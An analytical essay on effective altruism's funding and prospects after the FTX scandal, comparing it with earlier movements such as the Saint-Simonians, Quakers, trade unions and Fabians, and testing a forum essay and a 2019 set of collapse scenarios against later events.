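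In November 2025 *The Economist* offered a third view, that the movement was more prominent than its size would suggest. It is certainly small, as even the Centre's broadest count, which includes people who only clicked a link in the newsletter, is 58,000. Most Americans have never heard of the movement, but it is prominent in technology, philanthropy and AI policy, where a few thousand people and a very large fund have considerable influence.

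### A few fortunes again

The movement has continued to depend on a few very rich donors. After Bankman-Fried's money disappeared, it relied even more on Moskovitz and Tuna, and the Centre now gives the risk of relying too much on one funder as a main reason for raising money elsewhere. Giving What We Can's pledgers reduce this dependence a little. The organisation records more money from people who give between $10,000 and $100,000 than from donors in any other bracket, so its total depends much less on any one donor.

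The next large fortunes may come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, which went public in November 2026. Each of its seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to Fortune. As an illustration of the scale, if the company were worth $1 trillion and each co-founder owned 1 per cent of it, each would give away $8 billion. The total would be $56 billion, more than the $40 billion that MacAskill's figures implied for the whole movement in 2022.

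A pledge to give money away doesn't commit it to effective altruist causes. The documented connection is personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, now works on safety at Anthropic and is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario is the chief executive. It wouldn't be surprising if some of the money went to causes Karnofsky has spent his career on, but his marriage and job don't show that it will.

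Organisations that plan around these gifts would repeat what MacAskill did in 2022, when he counted the wealth of people who meant to give as potential funding. Shares can lose much of their value before anyone gives them away, as Facebook's did that year. Much of the movement's work is now about the dangers of AI, so a grantee funded by an AI company's shares would have a reason to go easy on the company, as some of Bankman-Fried's grantees admitted they had done with FTX.

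## How have earlier movements fared after a scandal?

In *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline*, posted in May 2025, a member of effective altruism's online forum examined five earlier movements that had grown, suffered a scandal and declined, to see whether any had recovered. Only the early Quakers had. He concluded that the most likely future for effective altruism was "gradual evaporation", in which the institutions stay open for years while members drop the name and the movement's influence fades.

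He chose movements that began among an intellectual elite, gained influence by persuasion instead of seeking power, suffered a scandal at least partly of their own making, and then went through a period of retreat. These criteria excluded the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, because they were a mass movement. The criteria also excluded the Levellers, radicals of the English Civil War whom Cromwell's army suppressed. In 1649 the Levellers' imprisoned leaders called themselves "commonly though unjustly styled Levellers", which reminded him of effective altruists who say they are only "adjacent".

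He acknowledged that he is not a historian and that he worked from memory, web searches and a language model's suggestions. He also assumed, without trying to prove it, that effective altruism was declining. Its growth in 2025 makes that doubtful. Some of his history is wrong in ways that affect the comparison.

### Three movements that faded

New Atheism grew out of blogs and the books that Richard Dawkins, Daniel Dennett, Sam Harris and Christopher Hitchens published between 2004 and 2007. Its followers got arguments, conferences and the company of other unbelievers, mostly online. In June 2011 the blogger Rebecca Watson described how a man had propositioned her in a hotel lift after a conference in Dublin. Dawkins mocked her complaint, and the quarrel that followed permanently divided the movement over feminism. Some members tried to start a successor called Atheism+, which soon failed,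 while others joined campaigns against "wokeness".

The scandal was only one cause of the movement's breakup. Religious conservatives, its main opponents, already looked weaker after losing their hold on the White House in 2008, and Hitchens died in December 2011. Older atheist organisations with paying members, such as American Atheists, carried on, and the movement's central opinion became more common as the share of Americans with no religion kept rising for years.

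The leaders of effective altruism knew this example well. In *Ask Me Anything!*, MacAskill (2019) named the New Atheists as the kind of culture to avoid and the Quakers as a good example. He hoped that about a tenth of the people who met effective altruists would want to join, that the rest would find them pleasant if nerdy, and that almost nobody would think they were jerks.

The Technocracy movement wanted engineers to run North America and to replace prices with certificates for energy. It became a craze in the winter of 1932–33, during the worst of the Depression. Newspapers then found that its leader, Howard Scott, had not had the engineering career he claimed, and in January 1933 he gave a rambling speech to a national radio audience. His colleagues at Columbia University broke with him. A rival committee lasted until 1936.

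Scott founded a stricter organisation, Technocracy Inc., whose members took a set study course and wore grey suits. It lasted for decades, mostly in the western states and Canada, but the movement never regained the attention it had in 1933. The uniforms may have kept committed members together and everyone else away, as embarrassing rules do in religious clubs. Technocracy was also meant as a remedy for the Depression, so Roosevelt's New Deal and the war would have hurt it under any leader.

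Moral Re-Armament began in the 1920s as the Oxford Group, which the American minister Frank Buchman built through house parties for students and the well connected. People confessed their faults to one another and tried to live by absolute moral standards. Its full-time workers had no salaries and lived on gifts, much as followers do in Weber's account of charismatic leadership. In August 1936 a New York newspaper quoted Buchman thanking heaven for Hitler as a defence against communism.

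The essay dates the decline from around then, but the movement's most influential years came later. In 1946 its Swiss supporters bought a large hotel at Caux, above Lake Geneva, where French and German politicians and trade unionists met after the war. Both governments later decorated Buchman. His death in 1961 did more damage than the scandal had. The movement then declined seriously, and by 1970 most of its American work had closed. A smaller body, now called Initiatives of Change, continues.

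The Oxford Group's most successful descendant is Alcoholics Anonymous, whose two founders both came from it. By 1939 the alcoholics had separated from Buchman's movement, but they kept much of its method, including confession and mutual support. They offered members a private benefit they badly wanted, help in staying sober. They later adopted rules that groups should fund themselves without outside money and that members should stay anonymous in the press. Under these rules, a disgraced donor can do little harm to Alcoholics Anonymous, and a disgraced member not much more. It is the neatest comparison in this history, though helping people stop drinking is a much clearer task than remaking the world.

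### The Saint-Simonian church

Henri de Saint-Simon, a French count who died in 1825, thought that scientists, artists and above all "industrials", meaning everyone engaged in production, should replace the old ruling class. A few disciples started a journal to spread his ideas. The historian Antoine Picon, in *Industrie et régénération sociale* (2016), puts the movement at several hundred followers by 1830. Brick, in *The Proffered Pen* (2011), writes that it could claim tens of thousands at its height, between 1829 and 1832. The higher figure presumably includes many who only came to the lectures and sermons and did little else.

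Saint-Simonianism was strongest among graduates of the École polytechnique, the state school for engineers and artillery officers. Of roughly 3,500 living graduates, Picon identifies about 60 committed members and a little over 70 sympathisers. Together they made up about 4 per cent of all graduates, but about one in seven of the elite mining engineers.

These were clever young men with dull jobs. Promotion was slow, and the state posted them to remote provinces. Jean Reynaud, a mining engineer, worked in Corsica, which had almost no mining industry, and he called his duties there "completely illusory". Saint-Simonians told such people that they ought to be organising society. They also promised ranks based on ability, which suited men who had grown up with competitive examinations. Effective altruism had a very similar appeal, since it also offered able graduates a more important use for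 their talents than the careers they could otherwise expect.

Some of the rewards were material. *De la théorie à la pratique*, a study of the movement's artists, records that in October 1831 the movement was housing 25 Parisian families in two buildings, and that sympathetic doctors and pharmacists had set up clinics across the city. It held weekly lectures for workers, and 330 workers had joined. Painters who had failed to make a career found comrades and a fatherly leader. These benefits were new and depended on the enthusiasm of people who would soon quarrel.

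Over the same few years the school had turned itself into a church. It copied the Catholic hierarchy, sent out missionaries, and put two "Supreme Fathers", Prosper Enfantin and Saint-Amand Bazard, at its head. Most of the engineers cared only for the economic and social programme, and its support for railways and cheap credit did not depend on the religion. One of them, Charles Didion, complained to the leaders that they had "two newspapers of the future and not one of the present".

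In the summer of 1831 Enfantin began to preach new ideas about marriage and the sexes, which much of the public took to mean sharing women. Bazard left in November, along with many other leaders. The following spring Enfantin retired with about 40 men to his house at Ménilmontant, outside Paris. The men had vowed to be celibate, contrary to the essay's suggestion that their community was too libertine for its time. They did their own housework and wore waistcoats that buttoned at the back, so that nobody could dress without another member's help.

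In the theory of religious clubs, a rule like this is very good at keeping out the half-hearted, but it did not save the group. On 27 and 28 August 1832 a Paris court tried Enfantin and his closest associates for outrage to public morals and for breaking the law on political associations. Smart (2005), in *The École Saint-Simonienne's Outrage to Public Morals*, argues that their real offence was to claim that society rests on a contract between man and woman, which challenged the usual story of how political order began. The government also had a more practical motive. It had come to see the movement as a threat after silk workers in Lyon revolted in the autumn of 1831, Brick writes, and had been looking for a chance to check it. The government's role makes this case an awkward fit with the rule against including movements that a state had repressed.

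After his release from prison in August 1833, Enfantin led some followers to Egypt to propose a canal between the Red Sea and the Mediterranean. The viceroy put them to work on a Nile dam instead, and several died. Félix Tourneux, an engineer, wrote on the boat home that he had had enough of Enfantin's "mystical and speculative" morality. By about 1835 nearly all the École polytechnique men had left, and by 1840 the movement was over.

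Picon says they left because of pressure from families and employers, disappointment at the leaders' quarrels, and the movement's failure to improve the lives of the poor. The state made it easy for engineers to leave. In 1834 the head of the civil engineering service wrote that it had taken back several who had been through the same enthusiasm, and had not regretted doing so. The artists and workers had no such posts to return to. The painter Raymond Bonheur, who had helped to run the movement's services in one district of Paris, left his family for six months to live at Ménilmontant. In February 1833 a fellow member reported that illness and poverty had "hovered over this family".

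The forum essay is badly wrong to say that the Saint-Simonian movement left little lasting mark. Michel Chevalier, who had edited its newspaper, became an economic adviser to Napoleon III and negotiated the 1860 free-trade treaty with Britain. Paulin Talabot and Didion ran railway companies, and Enfantin joined a railway board. In 1846 Enfantin set up a society to study a Suez canal, though Ferdinand de Lesseps built the canal without him. The essay also lists the philosopher Auguste Comte among those who left after the trial, but Comte had turned against the group years before.

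The Saint-Simonians fit neither explanation of fragility well. They had more religious features than effective altruism, and their new religion caused the split. They also looked after members, but too briefly to show what effect lasting rewards would have had. The engineers could get secure work, rank and influence more easily outside the movement, and they took their ideas with them when they left. The organisers who left Penn's effective altruism group to work on AI safety did something similar.

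### The Quakers after Nayler

The Quakers emerged in England around 1650. They believed that anyone could receive guidance directly from God, without a priest. This belief was exhilarating, but it left them no way to settle disputes between people who had received different guidance.

In October 1656 James Nayler, then about as prominent a Quaker as George Fox, rode into Bristol with companions singing around him, in imitation of Christ's entry into Jerusalem. (The forum essay instead dates the ride to Palm Sunday.) Nayler said it was a sign that Christ was present in everyone. Parliament called it blasphemy and, after days of debate, voted 96 to 82 against executing him. It sentenced him instead to be whipped, branded on the forehead and bored through the tongue with a hot iron. He stayed in prison until 1659 and died the next year.

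The Nayler affair gave the Quakers' enemies a clear example of where private inspiration led. Fox had already fallen out with Nayler and did not defend him. Yet the Quakers seem to have kept growing, and by the early 1660s there were tens of thousands of them, so they probably had no decline to recover from. They faced a worse danger after the monarchy returned in 1660. New laws punished Quakers for refusing oaths and for meeting to worship, and thousands went to prison.

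The best-known reform came ten years after Nayler's ride. In 1666, while Fox was a prisoner in Scarborough Castle, leading Friends met in London and issued a letter known as the *Testimony of the Brethren*. It put the judgement of the meeting above the guidance any individual claimed to have received. It said that anyone who refused that judgement could not hold office and should no longer be treated as a Friend. After his release Fox travelled the country setting up monthly meetings to apply the new order.

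The forum essay is partly right that the Quakers survived because Fox was willing to decentralise. The movement came to depend less on any one leader, as shown by the letter, which others wrote while he was in gaol. But individual members lost freedom, and in the 1670s a group in the north-west broke away because they thought the new meetings betrayed the original message.

Besides enforcing discipline, the monthly meetings made mutual aid routine. Friends had been collecting money for travelling preachers and prisoners since 1654, through a fund that Margaret Fell organised at Kendal. The meetings relieved the poor, supported prisoners' families, found apprenticeships for children and kept records of marriages. From the mid-1670s a standing committee in London recorded arrests and lobbied for those in prison. A Quaker who lost everything for the faith in 1680 could turn to people whose regular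 duty was to help, while effective altruists who lost their grants in November 2022 had no comparable support.

The Quakers are the best historical example of institutional crystallisation among the five, but we can't separate the effect of mutual aid from that of discipline, because the same meetings began providing both in the same years, to people who were also strong believers under attack. The discipline of the 1660s mainly concerned who could speak for Friends, and the close policing of members' business came almost a century later.

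The Quakers' strictness eventually lost them members. Meetings expelled members who married outsiders, and by the mid-nineteenth century Britain had fewer than 20,000 Quakers, well below the number in 1700. They dropped the rule around 1860. Kenya now has the most Quakers of any country, and evangelical branches recruited there in a way that the quiet British meetings did not.

### Trade unions and Fabians

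Secular movements, as well as religions, can come through a scandal in good shape. British trade unions did, although none of the essay's secular movements did. In October 1866 somebody exploded gunpowder in the house of a Sheffield saw grinder who had left his union. An official inquiry offered immunity to witnesses who told the truth, and in 1867 William Broadhead, the union's secretary, admitted to paying for a series of attacks, including a murder. That year a court also refused to help the boilermakers' union recover money a local treasurer had kept, because it regarded the union as an unlawful restraint on trade.

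The larger unions had a good defence after the Sheffield scandal because they insured their members. Since 1851 the Amalgamated Society of Engineers had charged each member about a shilling a week, which was a substantial sum, and paid those who were out of work, sick, injured or too old for the trade. Its officers could show a royal commission accounts that looked like an insurance society's. An engineer who was ashamed of Sheffield would still have lost the benefit of years of contributions by resigning. The unions held the first Trades Union Congress in 1868, and an Act of 1871 gave their funds legal protection.

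Private benefits plausibly explain much of this, but not all. Olson put more weight on compulsion, since many unions could keep non-members out of jobs. Unions also bargain over their own members' wages, whereas effective altruism's supporters don't stand to gain directly from its goals. Private benefits can also lose their value. The British state had long since taken over sick pay and unemployment benefit, and unions there have lost around half their members since 1979, though the loss of industrial jobs and new laws against the closed shop also played a part.

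The Fabian Society is closer to effective altruism. It was founded in 1884 as a small club of educated people who wanted to bring about socialism gradually, through research and persuasion, and it still exists. It never provided sick pay, but members got pamphlets, lectures, summer schools and the company of people like George Bernard Shaw. The Society survived H. G. Wells's attempt to take it over in 1906, and then gossip about his affair with the daughter of two prominent Fabians, which was embarrassing but much smaller than the FTX scandal.

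The Fabian Society probably lasted partly because it was cheap to run and partly because it joined the Labour Party at the start, so an ambitious young member could meet current and future ministers there. That private benefit came from Labour's success. When a member, Henry Hutchinson, left money for the Society's work in 1894, Sidney Webb used much of it to found a permanent institution, the London School of Economics, which soon had other income. The Fellowship of the New Life, the group from which the Fabians had split, sought the moral perfection of its own members and dissolved in 1898.

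### What the cases can and cannot show

| Movement | Scandal | Durable private rewards | Religious discipline | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Atheists | Quarrel over harassment, 2011 | None | None | Broke up within a few years |
| Saint-Simonians | Schism in 1831, trial in 1832 | Housing and clinics, too new to last | Strong, but newly invented | Gone by 1840, though its ideas and members did well |
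| Technocrats | Scott's exposure, 1933 | None | A secular version, with uniforms and study courses | A small remnant for decades |
| Moral Re-Armament | Buchman on Hitler, 1936 | Company, and upkeep that rested on gifts | Strong, under one leader | Influential into the 1950s, then shrank |
| Quakers | Nayler, 1656 | Poor relief and other help from the 1660s | Strong, under many meetings | Lasted |
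| British trade unions | Sheffield attacks, 1866 | Insurance and bargaining | None, though some compelled membership | Lasted |
| Fabian Society | Wells, 1906–09 | Few, mostly contacts | None | Lasted, always small |

Both movements with durable private rewards lasted. Of the three with religious discipline, two either did not last or survived only as a remnant, and the third also had private rewards. This pattern supports the argument about private benefits more than the argument about religion. But it is weak evidence, because the table covers only seven movements and whoever chose them knew how each had ended. The Fabians lasted with few private rewards, so such rewards are not necessary, at least for a small and inexpensive group.

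The forum essay has a more serious selection problem. Its fourth rule admits only movements that declined after their scandal, which partly explains its finding that recovery is rare. Suppose 100 movements suffer a scandal. Seventy carry on much as before and 30 decline, but 5 of those later recover. A movement's chance of surviving a scandal is then 75 in 100. But a study of only the 30 that declined would find that 5 recovered, and a reader might conclude that the next movement in trouble has a one in six chance. The essay's estimate of one in five is of this kind. It would apply to effective altruism only if effective altruism is in lasting decline, which the essay assumes from the outset.

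People remember a scandal better when the movement ended soon afterwards, which adds to the bias. That is why they remember Elevatorgate, the New Atheist quarrel, while few now connect trade unions, which survived, with the gunpowder attacks in Sheffield. Most movements also end within a century with or without a scandal, some because they achieved their aims. The Chartists faded after 1848, but five of their six demands eventually became law.

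One reader of the essay offered the animal welfare group that became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals as an example of recovery. Soon after its founding in 1824, it ran out of money, closed its office and met in coffee houses, and its main employee went to prison for its debts. A volunteer kept it going, and the future Queen Victoria and her mother later became its patrons. The volunteer's conviction and the patrons' prestige saved it. Neither is a durable private reward, and a theory that treats patrons only as a weakness would not have predicted the recovery.

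### A forecast from 2019

Three years before FTX failed, Rebecca Baron's *Movement Collapse Scenarios* (2019) asked effective altruists to imagine that it was 2024 and their movement no longer existed. She described four ways this might have happened, without claiming that any was likely. Her scenarios are worth checking against later events because she wrote them without knowing the outcome, whereas the historical comparisons were made in hindsight.

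| Baron's scenario | What she feared | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequestration | Leaders lose touch with ordinary members, who leave | Trust in leaders fell, but the wider membership did not dissolve |
| Attrition | People drift away faster than others replace them | Recruitment fell sharply in 2023 and has partly recovered |
| Dilution | Newcomers flood in and the name loses its meaning | Hardly anyone outside knows the name, and some members avoid it |
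| Distraction | The community becomes absorbed in itself and forgets its purpose | Disputed |

Attrition is the closest match to what happened to effective altruism. Baron thought that if members left, the movement might keep some institutions going by retaining "a billionaire or two", and could even continue work like Open Philanthropy's. Moskovitz and Tuna did fund much of the movement through 2023, although fewer members left than she had imagined.

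On distraction, hbesceli (2026) argues in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that the Centre for Effective Altruism has prioritised growth when it should first ask whether the movement lives by its own principles. He worries that the movement has become more ideological and less interested in the truth. Attendance figures can't show whether this has happened, and Baron herself warned that distraction is hard to recognise, because people can think up a plausible way for almost any activity to do good.

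In the comments, a reader, Ben Millwood, pointed out that all four scenarios were gradual and asked what a fraud at the Centre, Open Philanthropy or GiveWell would do. Baron replied that the movement had too many centres for one organisation's scandal to dissolve it, though a scandal could reduce trust, destroy that organisation and drive some people out. All three happened after November 2022, and the movement survived. She was more worried about a scandal that reached several organisations at once, which she thought possible because they shared so much information and so many staff. The FTX collapse came close to this, since two charities housed so many of the projects and both had taken FTX's money.

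In the same discussion, a member called Siebe Rozendal passed on a list from MacAskill that included a toxic brand, a public relations disaster among the leaders, and a slow loss of momentum, with New Atheism as the example for the first two. A writer in *Variously Effective Altruism* now calls effective altruism's brand so toxic that people use the label as a political accusation. Baron had said she would be horrified if admitting to being an effective altruist ever became embarrassing and bad for a career, as it now has for some members.

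Rozendal also defined collapse as a fall of more than half in the community's size and quality, and stagnation as anything between that and a doubling. New pledges fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, but the total number of pledgers kept growing and conference attendance recovered. By his definitions, this looks more like stagnation than collapse, unless the community's quality, which nobody has measured, fell much further than its size.

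The forecasters all looked for the danger inside the movement's own organisations. Millwood's three examples were a charity, a grantmaker and a charity evaluator, and Baron recommended that organisations be as open as possible. In August 2019 FTX was about four months old. Complete openness at the Centre for Effective Altruism might have made more people aware of the complaints about Alameda, but it would not have shown anyone FTX's accounts.
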